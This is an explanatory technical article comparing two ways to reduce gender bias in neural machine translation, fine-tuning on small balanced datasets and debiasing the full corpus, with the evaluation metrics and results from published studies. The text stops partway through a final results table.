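# Changing a trained translation model's behaviour with a small curated dataset, compared with debiasing the full training set

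## Translation models, their training data and the two ways to change them

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one human language into another. For decades the leading systems relied on counts of how often words and phrases matched across two languages. Since about 2016 the better systems have used neural machine translation (NMT), in which a single large neural network translates the source sentence directly. The network learns from millions of sentences that people have already translated, and it picks up patterns in those texts as well as vocabulary. In one well-documented pattern, an English sentence about a female doctor often becomes a German sentence about a man.

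Someone who wants to remove such a habit can either change the training sentences and train a new model, or train the existing model a little further on a small set of sentences that show the desired behaviour. Researchers have compared these two methods most directly in the case of gender.

### Training and decoding

A training example for an NMT model is a pair: a sentence in the source language, say English, and a human translation of it, say into German. Software first cuts both sentences into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. The model then assigns a probability to the translation. It does so one token at a time, and Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, writes the result as a product:

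P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | y₁, x) · P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

Here x is the source sentence and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens of the translation in order. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the whole source sentence and the translation tokens before it.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the human translation (the "reference") becomes more probable. It does this by minimising the loss, which is the sum of −log P over the tokens of the reference. A reference token to which the model gives a probability of 0.96 adds about 0.04 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.04 adds about 3.2. After each batch of sentences, an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss has no separate term for describing the people in a sentence correctly, so the model learns about them only what helps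 it predict the references.

Once the model is in use, there is no reference translation, so the system has to find a probable translation itself. This is called decoding. Stahlberg points out that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe, so the system can't try them all. The crudest shortcut is greedy search, which takes the most probable token at each step and never goes back. It can pick a probable first token and then find that every continuation is improbable.

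Beam search, the usual method, reduces that risk by keeping several partial translations at each step. With a beam of two, the system extends both current candidates by every possible next token, multiplies the probabilities, keeps the two most probable results and repeats. A first token that ranked second can therefore still appear in the final translation if its continuations are probable enough. Beam search can also miss the most probable translation, but less often.

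This procedure affects gender in translation in two ways. The system generates its output from left to right, so an early choice affects every later one. It also searches for the most probable output, so a gendered form that is modestly but consistently more common in the training data can be chosen nearly every time.

### Grammatical gender

English marks gender mainly in pronouns. German, Italian and many other languages also mark it on nouns, articles and adjectives, so a translator into those languages often has to specify a gender that the English noun doesn't. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, give the example "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy." A human translator would take "she" to mean the doctor and write *die Ärztin*, the German for a female doctor, instead of the masculine *der Arzt*.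 The model also receives the whole English sentence, including the pronoun, before it writes the first German word. But its training data contains a great many examples of "doctor" translated as *Arzt*, and if the association it learns from them is strong enough, it will write *Arzt* despite the pronoun.

The mistake can then spread to other words. Saunders and Byrne gave their baseline model, which they had not yet tried to correct, the sentence "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty." The model translated "the developer" as the masculine *den Entwickler*, and then translated "she" as *er*, which means "he". The English pronoun is clearly feminine, but a masculine pronoun was more likely to follow the masculine noun the model had already produced.

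Some sentences have no single correct gender in translation. "The doctor had been busy" doesn't indicate the doctor's gender, and by convention the German would probably be masculine. German also lacks a widely accepted set of forms for non-binary people. Saunders and Byrne set both problems aside and work on sentences that make a person's gender clear.

### What the training data contain

In *The practical ethics of bias reduction in machine translation*, Tomalin, Byrne and colleagues (2021) looked in the data for the source of the habit. Their English–German corpus has 17.2 million sentence pairs, from sources ranging from web pages to translations of the Bible. They counted gendered words in a random 5 percent of it. The profession words below are German translations of the English words.

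| Masculine form | Count | Feminine form | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 38,990 | she | 11,068 |
| Arzt (doctor) | 853 | Ärztin | 35 |
| Architekt (architect) | 669 | Architektin | 19 |
| Ingenieur (engineer) | 451 | Ingenieurin | 6 |
| Lehrer (teacher) | 1,125 | Lehrerin | 147 |
| Pfleger (nurse) | 7 | Schwester, Pflegerin | 64 |

In the training data, "he" is about three and a half times as common as "she". For doctors the imbalance is far larger, at roughly 24 to 1. (Tomalin and colleagues write "38 times", which does not match their own counts.) In contrast, 45.5 percent of doctors in Germany were women in 2014. Part of the gap arises because German writers often use the masculine noun for anyone in the profession, so the 853 instances of *Arzt* do not all refer to men. This makes no difference to training, because the model is trained on "doctor" paired with *Arzt* either way.

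The loss is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. *Arzt* makes up 96 percent of the 888 cases, so a model that had only these counts to learn from would give it a probability of about 0.96. Decoding then picks the most probable word, so the output contains *Arzt* every time.

Tomalin and colleagues use the term "bias amplification" for systems whose biases are greater than those in their training data. For example, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) cites a finding by Thaler and colleagues that the language model OLMo-7B amplifies the links between gender and occupation in its training text.

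Raw word counts don't show how words are used. "Girl" appears 2,365 times in the English sample and "boy" only 820, but this imbalance doesn't necessarily favour women. Many of the contexts are sexualised, presumably because so much of the text comes from the web, and evening out the counts would not change that.

Tomalin and colleagues take seriously the objection that a corpus reflecting how people really write may not be biased at all. If the skew exists in the population, they note, removing it arguably biases the data in a direction that someone prefers. They assume that less biased systems are desirable, but concede that there is little evidence of a social benefit. The dispute hardly matters for a sentence like the one about the busy doctor, because the English uses "she" and a masculine translation is wrong whatever one thinks about the proper share of women in a corpus.

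Newer systems still have this problem. Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of general text, now lead in translation quality. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) compared some of them with older translation models on WinoMT, which tests whether a translation gives a person the right grammatical gender. From English into Italian, the translation-tuned language model TowerInstruct was right 58.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.9 percent for the older model mBART.

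Later in the year, the same group tested newer models on English that gives no clue to gender, replacing "he" and "she" with "they". Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, report that the German translations from TowerPlus, the model that had best followed gendered pronouns, were then 89.4% masculine and 10.6% feminine. The researchers also switched off a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. This badly impaired the model's handling of feminine forms but hardly changed that of masculine ones, which is consistent with the masculine being a default that context has to override.

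For some professions, the default is feminine. In July 2026, ChatGPT translated an English sentence that referred to a housekeeper as "he" into Italian and used *la governante*, which means a female housekeeper.

### Domains, fine-tuning and forgetting

Translation researchers were using domain adaptation to change trained models long before anyone applied it to gender. A domain is roughly a kind of text. *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (Saunders, 2021) describes three elements that can define one: provenance (where the text comes from), topic (what it is about, which shows in the vocabulary) and genre (its function and style). A job advertisement and a product specification from the same company may share a topic but differ in genre. A model trained only on news will probably translate medical papers badly, and domain adaptation aims to fix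 this without training a new model from scratch.

Fine-tuning is the default way to adapt a trained translation model to a new domain. An engineer continues training the model on data from that domain, with the same loss as before. The new dataset might contain thousands of sentence pairs, compared with millions in the original.

Saunders traces the fine-tuning of complete NMT models to Luong and Manning (2015), in *Stanford neural machine translation systems for spoken language domains*. To translate TED talks, they took English–German models trained on 4.5 million sentence pairs of mostly formal text and trained them further on 200,000 pairs from talks. The original training took seven to ten days on a graphics processor and the extra training took three to five hours, according to the slides for the paper (Luong, 2015, *Neural Machine Translation for Spoken Language Domains*). On a set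 of unseen talks, a single model's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a human translation, rose from 25.6 to 29.4.

One of Luong's examples shows the change more clearly than the score does. A speaker begins "Yeah. Yeah. So what will happen is that…", and the unadapted model produced twelve *Ja*s followed by *dass dass dass*. After fine-tuning, the model produced a normal German sentence. The networks of 2015 were recurrent, a design that the Transformer has since replaced, but the basic procedure is the same today.

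A model that is good at domain A and is then fine-tuned on domain B often becomes good at B and much worse at A. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the loss during fine-tuning covers only the new sentences, so nothing in it stops the parameters from drifting away from values that worked for the old ones. This was not a concern for Luong and Manning, because they wanted a system for talks and tested it on talks. A related problem, overfitting, is common when the new set is very small or repetitive. The model then does very well on sentences just like those in the set but makes mistakes on small variations.

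### Treating the absence of a bias as a domain

Saunders and Byrne hypothesise that the absence of gender bias can count as a small domain, even though it is not a kind of text in the ordinary sense. If so, a model could adapt to it as it would to TED talks, and a small, well-made set of sentences might work better than trying to clean up the entire training corpus.

Saunders argues in the 2021 survey that gender can be treated as a domain because the sentences that cause trouble share a recognisable vocabulary. They contain gendered terms that go against the stereotype, such as "female doctor" and "male nurse", even though they can come from news reports, novels or patents, which have no topic or genre in common. On this view, biased models already behave as if gender were a domain. They infer gender from words like "doctor" and "nurse" even where the sentence gives no grounds for it, and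 the task is to control that inference more sensibly.

The analogy has a practical limit. A company can send talks to the model for talks and everything else to the general model, but it can't sort incoming text into biased and unbiased in the same way, because female engineers are mentioned in ordinary text that the system must still translate well. Saunders therefore classifies gender as a *multi-domain* problem, in which the adapted model has to keep its old abilities. Forgetting matters much more here than it did for Luong and Manning.

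Engineers can reduce gender bias in a translation model in two ways. In corpus debiasing, they remove, repeat or add sentence pairs until the full training data no longer favour one gender, then train a new model from scratch. This approach is in line with the European Union's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, under which developers should deal with biases in a dataset before training on it. Corpus debiasing requires the original data, enough computing power for a complete training run and a way to change both languages of a pair in step. In fine-tuning on a small trusted set, engineers leave the corpus as it is. They write or check a few hundred sentence pairs in which women and men appear equally often in the same professions, then briefly continue training the finished model on them. They need access to the model but not to its original training data, and they have to guard against the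 damage that such narrow training can do to its other translations.

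## Measuring the behaviour before changing it

An engineer who plans to fine-tune a translation model on a few hundred sentences should test it first to get a baseline. The test needs to measure at least how often the model gives a person the right gender, which is the behaviour to be changed, and how well it translates in general, so that any damage shows up. Researchers usually measure the first with WinoMT and the second with BLEU, though both can be misleading.

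### How WinoMT works

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, which combines two existing English test sets, Winogender and WinoBias. Both test whether software can work out whom a pronoun refers to. In a typical sentence, "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" refers to the doctor, so a correct Spanish translation uses *la doctora*.

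Of the 3,888 sentences, 1,826 refer to a man, 1,822 to a woman and 240 to someone of unstated gender. (These are the published totals, but the figures for the two source sets add up to 1,822 men and 1,826 women, which makes no practical difference.) WinoMT also has two subsets of 1,584 sentences each. In the "pro-stereotypical" subset, the person's gender is the more common one for that job in US labour statistics, as with a female nurse, and in the "anti-stereotypical" subset it is the less common one.

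Scoring a model takes four steps:

1. The model translates all the sentences.
2. An alignment program works out which word of each translation corresponds to which English word. This locates the translation of "doctor".
3. A morphological analyser, which reads grammatical information from the form of a word, determines the gender of the word located. For Arabic it only has to look for one letter that marks the feminine.
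4. The software compares this gender with the "gold" gender, the correct answer stored with the English sentence.

The procedure needs no human translations, so it is cheap to run and to extend to new languages, but it does make mistakes. Stanovsky and colleagues asked native speakers to judge 100 translations for each system and language. The software's results matched their judgments 87 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent agreement among the native speakers. Some errors come from the languages themselves. In Hebrew, for example, the male and female words for "baker" look identical without vowel marks.

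Sometimes the software finds no gender, and WinoMT counts this as an error. Manna and colleagues report that this happened in 12.8 percent of TowerInstruct's Italian translations. The model scored 58.6 percent, but its true accuracy could be as high as 71.4 percent if all those translations were right.

The 240 neutral sentences are also a problem because the target languages rarely have a neutral form for a person. A model that translated every man and woman correctly but no neutral person would score 93.8 percent. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) warns that scores on these sentences can't be interpreted meaningfully. In Russian, the analyser labels some masculine forms as neutral, so a model can score points by defaulting to the masculine.

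### Four measures and a trap

*Accuracy* is the percentage of sentences in which the model translates the person with the right gender. A model that translated everyone as male would score 47 percent, so a score near 50 is very poor.

*ΔG* compares performance on men and women using the F₁ score. For women, this combines precision (of the people translated as women, the share who should be women) and recall (of the people who should be women, the share translated as women):

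F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ΔG is the F₁ score for men minus the F₁ score for women. Zero is ideal, and a positive value means the model does better with men.

*ΔS* is the accuracy on pro-stereotypical sentences minus the accuracy on anti-stereotypical ones, and is ideally zero. Stanovsky and colleagues describe it as a difference in F₁, but *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (Kappl, 2025) points out that their published code uses accuracy.

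*M:F* is the number of people translated as men divided by the number translated as women. It should be close to 1. Saunders and Byrne added it because ΔS can be badly misleading without it.

Their own English–Spanish baseline shows why. Its accuracy is 49.6 percent, its ΔG is 36.7, and it produces more than six masculine translations for every feminine one. Yet its ΔS is only 2.0, compared with 15.0 to 23.2 for the four commercial systems tested in 2019, so by that measure alone it seems almost free of stereotypes.

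If the ratio is exactly 6 to 1 and the model ignores both the pronoun and the profession, it chooses the masculine 86 percent of the time, so it gets 86 percent of the men right and 14 percent of the women. Each subset contains equal numbers of men and women, so its accuracy is 50 percent on both the pro-stereotypical and the anti-stereotypical sentences. ΔS is zero because the model is equally likely to treat someone as a man whatever their job.

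ΔG can mislead too. In 2019 Microsoft Translator had a ΔG of 0.0 from English into German and the highest accuracy of any system in the study. Its ΔS was 30.2. It handled men and women equally well on average but did far worse when their jobs went against gender stereotypes.

### Scores of commercial and current systems

The table gives accuracy, ΔG and ΔS, in that order, for translation from English. The commercial scores are from Stanovsky and colleagues.

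| System | Spanish | German | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, 2019 | 53.1 / 23.4 / 21.3 | 59.4 / 12.5 / 12.5 | 53.7 / 7.9 / 37.8 |
| Microsoft Translator, 2019 | 47.3 / 36.8 / 23.2 | 74.1 / 0.0 / 30.2 | 48.1 / 14.9 / 32.9 |
| Amazon Translate, 2019 | 59.4 / 15.4 / 22.3 | 62.4 / 12.0 / 16.7 | 50.5 / 10.3 / 47.3 |
| SYSTRAN, 2019 | 45.6 / 46.3 / 15.0 | 48.6 / 34.5 / 10.3 | 46.6 / 20.5 / 24.5 |
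| Saunders and Byrne, baseline | 49.6 / 36.7 / 2.0 | 60.1 / 18.6 / 13.4 | 51.3 / 15.1 / 26.4 |

The baselines that Saunders and Byrne set out to improve were about as good as the commercial products of the time.

Better translation models tend to get gender right more often. In *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2023) compared seven versions of three multilingual models and found a correlation of 0.98 between general quality and WinoMT accuracy. But ΔS also rose with quality, with a correlation of 0.91, and they conclude that better models rely more on stereotypes. Part of that rise may be due to the problem described above. The weakest model's large ΔG suggests a strong masculine default, which keeps ΔS low.

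Kappl tested newer systems in 2025 with 288 German sentences modelled on WinoMT. This is an easier task in principle, because the German noun already shows the gender. Google Translate nevertheless turned *die Managerin*, a female manager, into the masculine Spanish *el gerente*. These are the accuracies for three of the seven target languages:

| System | Spanish | Italian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
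| Google Translate | 66.8 | 52.0 | 42.7 |
| Microsoft Translator | 62.0 | 51.8 | 46.4 |
| Amazon Translate | 72.7 | 58.9 | 47.3 |
| DeepL | 83.1 | 61.9 | 42.3 |
| SYSTRAN | 94.1 | 70.9 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8 | 75.5 | 55.4 |

The language model GPT-4o-mini came first in all seven languages. The true figures may all be higher, since the alignment program often failed on the German sentences. The scores also can't show how far any system has improved since 2019, because the source language is different and the test is much smaller.

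*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested how more recent models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, translate from Basque, which has no grammatical gender even in its pronouns. Neither gender is wrong in these translations, so the paper compared them with employment figures for the Basque Country. Every system favoured the masculine. Women make up 96.5 percent of housekeepers in those figures, yet the published bias score implies that about 85 percent of the Spanish translations for housekeepers, averaged over all systems, were masculine. This comparison measures a model's default rather than its errors, and a model with a strong default could still translate a clear "she" correctly.

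### Following the pronoun or guessing

A model can translate a WinoMT sentence correctly without using the pronoun. If it always translates "librarian" as the feminine *bibliotecaria*, it will be right whenever the librarian is a woman. Stanovsky and colleagues found a sign of such guessing when they described the women in WinoMT as "pretty" and the men as "handsome". Google Translate's accuracy in Spanish rose from 53.1 to 63.5 percent, although the pronouns already made the genders clear.

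Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, therefore score sentences in pairs. The two sentences are identical except for the pronoun:

- The analyst consulted with the librarian because **she** knows a lot about books.
- The analyst consulted with the librarian because **he** knows a lot about books.

A pair counts as correct only if the model writes *la bibliotecaria* for the first and *il bibliotecario* for the second. *Minimal pair accuracy* is the percentage of correct pairs.

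In 2026, Manna and colleagues extended the test to decoder-only models, in which a single network reads the prompt and writes the answer. Most large language models use this design, whereas older translation models such as OPUS-MT and mBART have an encoder that reads the source and a separate decoder that writes the translation. The researchers also measured what they call *prior bias*, the share of masculine forms when "they" replaces "he" or "she". All figures are percentages for English into Italian.

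| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Minimal pair accuracy | Masculine with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6 | 70.1 | 20.6 | 6.1 | – |
| mBART | 60.9 | 83.2 | 46.5 | 38.5 | – |
| Llama2 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 23.3 | 13.1 | 85.3 |
| TowerBase | 47.4 | 78.4 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 85.6 |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6 | 72.9 | 52.0 | 36.7 | 75.2 |

OPUS-MT's accuracy was 42.6 percent, but it adapted to the pronoun in only about one pair in sixteen. Minimal pair accuracy is stricter because the model must get both halves of a pair right, so the score can't be higher than its accuracy on the harder half. Even so, a model that followed every pronoun would score 100 percent on both measures.

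The last three rows are Llama2 and two models built from it. TowerBase is Llama2 trained further on multilingual text, which changed the results here very little. TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained further on translation instructions. This second step raised accuracy on women by 29 points but lowered accuracy on men by more than 5, a loss that can't be seen in the single accuracy figure. Fine-tuning on gender-balanced sentences could have the same effect, which is a good reason to report the two groups separately.

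WinoMT also scores the gender of only one of the two people in each sentence, so it misses errors in the other person's gender. Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that its sentences are synthetic and that a model could probably overfit to them easily. That matters when the fine-tuning data also consist of short sentences about professions.

*ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) also criticises the lack of variety in such tests, and labels gender on every relevant word in more natural text. In one example, "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice", the Italian translation describes the same "you" with the feminine *asciutta* and then the masculine *bravo*. A test that checks one profession per sentence would miss this inconsistency.

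### Natural sentences with gender-swapped twins

*MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) takes its English sentences from Wikipedia instead of writing them from a template. For each sentence about a woman or a man, an annotator wrote a version with the gender reversed, and professional translators translated both. The sentences in one pair begin "Her family moved to the midwest where she was educated" and "His family moved to the midwest where he was educated." The French translations use *elle* and *éduquée* in the first and *il* and *éduqué* in the second. The main test set has 600 sentences, including the reversed versions, for each of eight target languages.

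Because the two human translations differ only in gender, a program can find the words that mark gender. The model's output is wrong if it contains any word that appears in the opposite-gender translation but not in the correct one. For the woman in the example, *il* or *éduqué* would make the output wrong. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both versions right, the same principle as in minimal pair accuracy.

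A model can pass this test by leaving out the clause about her education, since it then uses no masculine word. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues used *explicit accuracy*, which also requires at least one word that is in *R* but not in *C*, such as *elle*. Averaged over the eight languages, the multilingual model SMaLL-100 scored 57.9 percent on ordinary accuracy and 43.8 percent on explicit accuracy. However, the stricter rule can unfairly fail a model for using a valid feminine synonym that the human translator didn't choose.

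A second part of MT-GenEval contains sentences in which a person's gender is clear only from an earlier sentence. Human judges found that three commercial systems got between 50.5 and 61.3 percent of these right, depending on the language, not much better than guessing. The automatic measure agreed reasonably well with the human judges on this part. Currey and colleagues couldn't check the measure properly on the paired sentences because their human judges disagreed too much with each other.

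### BLEU, COMET and general quality

WinoMT has no reference translations, so measuring general translation quality requires a separate test set. Saunders and Byrne used about 3,000 news sentences each for German and Spanish, and about 1,000 sentences from talks for Hebrew. Their baseline models had BLEU scores of 42.7, 27.8 and 23.8 respectively. Each score is a starting point for comparison with later versions of the same model on the same sentences. The scores can't be used to rank the three models against each other, because BLEU depends heavily on the language and the test set.

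The formula for this word-overlap score is:

BLEU = 100 × *b* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^¼

Here *p*₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, *p*₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to *p*₄. The factor *b* lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. BLEU gives no credit for a good synonym and doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, so writing *der Arzt* for *die Ärztin* lowers the score about as much as any other two wrong words.

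Only about 12 percent of the sentences in Saunders and Byrne's English–German training data contain a gendered English word such as "she" or "man". If the test set is similar, a model could become much better at translating gender while its BLEU score hardly changed. BLEU is therefore not very useful for finding gender errors in ordinary text, but a large drop after fine-tuning is a good warning that something else has broken.

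BLEU is more informative about gender when each test sentence has a male and a female version. Currey and colleagues compared the BLEU scores of three commercial systems on such pairs. Averaged over all eight languages, the male versions scored 9.6 points higher, although in Arabic there was almost no gap. The gendered words were only part of the reason. One of the researchers' own models translated "I wanted my father back" as "I wanted my father", which is close, but when the sentence was about a mother, it wrote that the speaker had taken care of her.

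COMET, a newer measure, uses a neural network to predict how a person would rate a translation. The network converts the source, the output and the reference into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. COMET can give a high score to a good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. But it is also a trained model, so it may have learned the bias under study.

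*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) found gender bias in related measures that don't use a reference translation. When the English left the gender open, most of them scored a masculine translation higher than an otherwise identical feminine one. When the sentence made the gender clear, one of them, CometKiwi 22, still scored the wrong form higher in 11 percent of cases, and made this error 1.7 times as often for women as for men. Such a measure could lower a model's score for correctly producing more feminine forms. The study didn't cover the standard version of COMET, which uses a reference translation and may be less affected.

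### What gender errors cost people

These scores don't show whether the errors matter to anyone. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured the work needed to correct them. They gave 88 people, mostly professional translators, sentences that Google Translate had translated from English into Italian, Spanish or German. Each participant corrected some translations to refer to a woman and others to refer to a man, and never saw the same sentence twice.

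Participants took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes to correct a set of 250 sentences into feminine translations, and 1 hour 8 minutes to correct it into masculine ones. They had to change 221 of the feminine sentences and 64 of the masculine ones. Savoldi and colleagues write that the feminine versions needed four times as many edits, but the averages in their results give a ratio of about 3.2.

Most of the test sentences didn't indicate gender in English, so Google Translate could not have determined which form the participant would need. One set did indicate gender, which makes it the fairest comparison for outright errors. In that set, the feminine versions still took 36 percent longer and needed 58 percent more editing.

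The researchers also estimated what a client would pay for the English–Italian work. At a rate that depends on the amount of editing, the feminine versions would cost €202.63 and the masculine ones €177.30. This gap exists only because the feminine average fell just above a threshold in the price list. At a flat rate per word, the price would be the same for both, and the translator would do the extra editing on the feminine versions unpaid.

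Savoldi and colleagues then checked whether automatic scores predicted the extra effort. For each sentence, they compared the gap in BLEU between the feminine and masculine versions with the gap in editing. The correlation was only −0.19, and COMET did worse.

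## Writing the small trusted set

During fine-tuning, a model can learn any pattern in a small trusted set, including unintended ones. If most of the women in the set were nurses, the model would learn to link women with nursing as well as to follow pronouns. One way to prevent this is to write each sentence twice, once about a man and once about a woman, and change nothing else.

### The handcrafted set

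Saunders and Byrne did this with a single template: "The [profession] finished [his or her] work." They took the professions from a published list based on US labour statistics and merged the specialities, so that industrial engineers and locomotive engineers both became "engineer". This gave them 194 professions and 388 sentences. One pair looks like this in English and German:

- The trainer finished **his** work. *Der Trainer beendete seine Arbeit.*
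- The trainer finished **her** work. *Die Trainerin beendete ihre Arbeit.*

The English sentences differ by one word and the German ones by three. Each profession appears once with each pronoun, so the profession doesn't help predict whether the German sentence starts with *der* or *die*. If a model always gave the masculine article a probability of 0.96, its average loss on the article over the two sentences would be about 1.6. If it gave each article a probability of 0.5, the average would be 0.69. The model has to use the pronoun to get this loss close to zero.

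Saunders and Byrne translated the masculine and feminine templates by hand. For the professions, they used machine translation and checked the results manually. Checking is quick because once the two templates are right, only the profession and the words that agree with it can be wrong. Adding a language takes little more than two template translations and a list of job titles.

One drawback is that every sentence contains only one person and one pronoun. A model could correctly learn to give a person the gender of the pronoun that refers to them, or wrongly learn to give everyone in the sentence the gender of whatever pronoun appears, since both rules fit all 388 sentences equally well. Saunders and Byrne acknowledge that the set contains no examples that require working out whom a pronoun refers to. They expected that more complex sentences might raise WinoMT scores further but would be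 harder to produce for new languages.

### Leaving out the professions in the test

Many of the 194 professions also occur in WinoMT, so a model might score better after fine-tuning only because it had learned the feminine forms of uncommon job titles, without becoming better at following pronouns.

To separate the two effects, Saunders and Byrne made a "no-overlap" version of the set by removing every sentence whose profession occurs in WinoMT, which left 216. They then added 172 sentences such as "The tall man finished his work" and "The tall woman finished her work" to bring the total back to the original 388.

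Fine-tuning on the no-overlap set still made the model more accurate in all three languages, though by less than the full set did, so memorised job titles can't explain the whole improvement. They may not explain the whole difference between the two results either, because "man" and "woman" already state the person's gender, so the added sentences give the model less practice in using the pronoun. The no-overlap set also still resembles WinoMT in other ways, since it is mostly short sentences about people at work.

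### Gender tags and a second person

Later the same year, *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2020) extended the no-overlap set in four ways, called V1 to V4. In each design, a tag after the profession marks the person's gender. The tag is an extra item in the model's vocabulary and appears only in the English text. It is shown here as (M) for masculine, (F) for feminine or (N) for neutral.

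| Design | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | the trainer (M) finished his work | der Trainer beendete seine Arbeit |
| V2 | the trainer (F) finished the work | die Trainerin beendete die Arbeit |
| V3 | the trainer (N) and the choreographer (M) finished the work | DEF TrainerW_END und der Choreograf beendeten die Arbeit |
| V4 | the trainer (F), the choreographer (N) | die Trainerin, DEF ChoreografW_END |

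V1 only adds the tag, so the model can still rely on "his" or "her". V2 replaces the pronoun with "the", which leaves the tag as the only clue. V3 adds a second person of a different gender. Applying one tag to everyone in the sentence fits the original set, but here it gets one of the two people wrong. V4 keeps both people but shortens the sentence to something like a pair of dictionary entries, which makes it easier to translate into a new language. It also drops the sentences about tall men and women.

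The second person largely worked as intended, especially in V3. But a person or a program has to add tags to any text before the model translates it.

The capital letters in the table are placeholders. Spanish speakers have proposed neutral endings such as *-e* and *-x*, but the researchers didn't want to prescribe one. They used DEF for a neutral article and W_END for a neutral ending. These could in principle stand for whatever forms a community adopts. The researchers also made versions of each design with only masculine and feminine forms, for comparison with the earlier work.

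### Balanced sentences from Wikipedia

Template sentences are unlike the text people normally translate. *GeBioToolkit* (Costa-jussà, Li Lin and España-Bonet, 2019) describes a program that collects real sentences from Wikipedia. It starts with articles about living people and finds the articles about the same people in other languages. A neural network turns each sentence into an embedding, and the program pairs sentences whose embeddings are unusually close. It counts pronouns to decide whether an article is about a man or a woman, and discards surplus sentences about men.

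For English, Spanish and Catalan, the program found 81,405 sentences, almost two thirds of them from biographies of men. After balancing and cleaning, the researchers published 16,000 sentences as extracted and another 2,000 that native or fluent speakers had corrected.

They also asked seven speakers to judge 50 of the uncorrected sentences in all three languages. On average, the judges found that 87.5 percent had the same meaning in each. A typical fault is that one sentence includes information the other lacks. In one pair, the Spanish sentence says that a man named Mahrez married and had a daughter in 2015, while the English one mentions only the marriage. To catch such cases, the program drops pairs in which one sentence is at least 20 percent longer than the other.

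Costa-jussà and de Jorge (2020), in *Fine-tuning Neural Machine Translation on Gender-Balanced Datasets*, used the program to build a larger English–Spanish set from biographies. They extracted about 27,000 sentences about women and 47,000 about men, then removed sentences about men until the numbers matched, which left 54,000 pairs. Their baseline model was trained on 2 million sentence pairs from European Parliament proceedings. They fine-tuned it on the biographies alone, on the biographies plus 5 to 40 percent of the parliamentary data, and on both corpora in full. They included the parliamentary data to prevent forgetting. For comparison, they also trained a model from scratch on both corpora.

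The table shows BLEU from English into Spanish and accuracy on WinoMT in percent. ΔS is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Training | BLEU | Accuracy, all | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 26.9 | 46.6 | 53.5 | 44.3 | 9.2 |
| From scratch on both corpora | 28.4 | 47.3 | 56.2 | 39.0 | 17.2 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies | 27.5 | 48.3 | 59.3 | 43.1 | 16.2 |
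| Fine-tuned on biographies and 40% of old data | 28.6 | 49.0 | 59.0 | 45.0 | 14.0 |
| Fine-tuned on both corpora | 28.7 | 49.8 | 66.3 | 44.5 | 21.8 |

General translation quality improved, but overall accuracy on gender rose by at most 3.2 points. Accuracy rose substantially only for people whose jobs fit the stereotype for their gender, where a guess based on the stereotype would also have been right. For people whose jobs go against the stereotype, it never rose by more than 0.7 points. Costa-jussà and de Jorge conclude that their method can reduce gender bias by up to 12.5 percent, but only the sentences that fit the stereotype show a gain of about that size. They also concede that the models are still biased.

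A corpus with equal numbers of sentences about women and men can still be unbalanced in other ways. One sentence in the earlier corpus begins "His poetry is characterized by a colloquial language", which is *Su poesía se caracteriza por un lenguaje coloquial* in Spanish. It counts as a sentence about a man, but none of the Spanish words depends on the poet's gender, so the model learns nothing about gender from it. The women and men in the biographies also have different jobs. In the 2,000 corrected sentences, sport and religion were among the most uneven fields. Costa-jussà and de Jorge suggest reversing the gender in each sentence as a next step, so that both genders would appear in the same professions.

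### Natural sentences in matched pairs

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023) took that step and compared the result with the handcrafted set on the same models. They searched their training corpora for sentences of up to 20 words with exactly one gendered pronoun and one profession, and kept at most ten per profession. Software then reversed the gender in both languages. English usually needs only a new pronoun, but in French, *Le soldat allemand est très content* ("The German soldier is very happy") has to become *La soldate allemande est très contente*. A statistical model identified the words to change, and the software looked up most of the new forms in a dictionary.

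With the originals included, this produced 413 sentence pairs for Spanish, 1,019 for French and 1,041 for Italian. These are the resulting accuracies on WinoMT:

| Fine-tuning data | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 55.8 | 53.5 | 41.2 |
| 388 template sentences | 76.8 | 78.2 | 56.8 |
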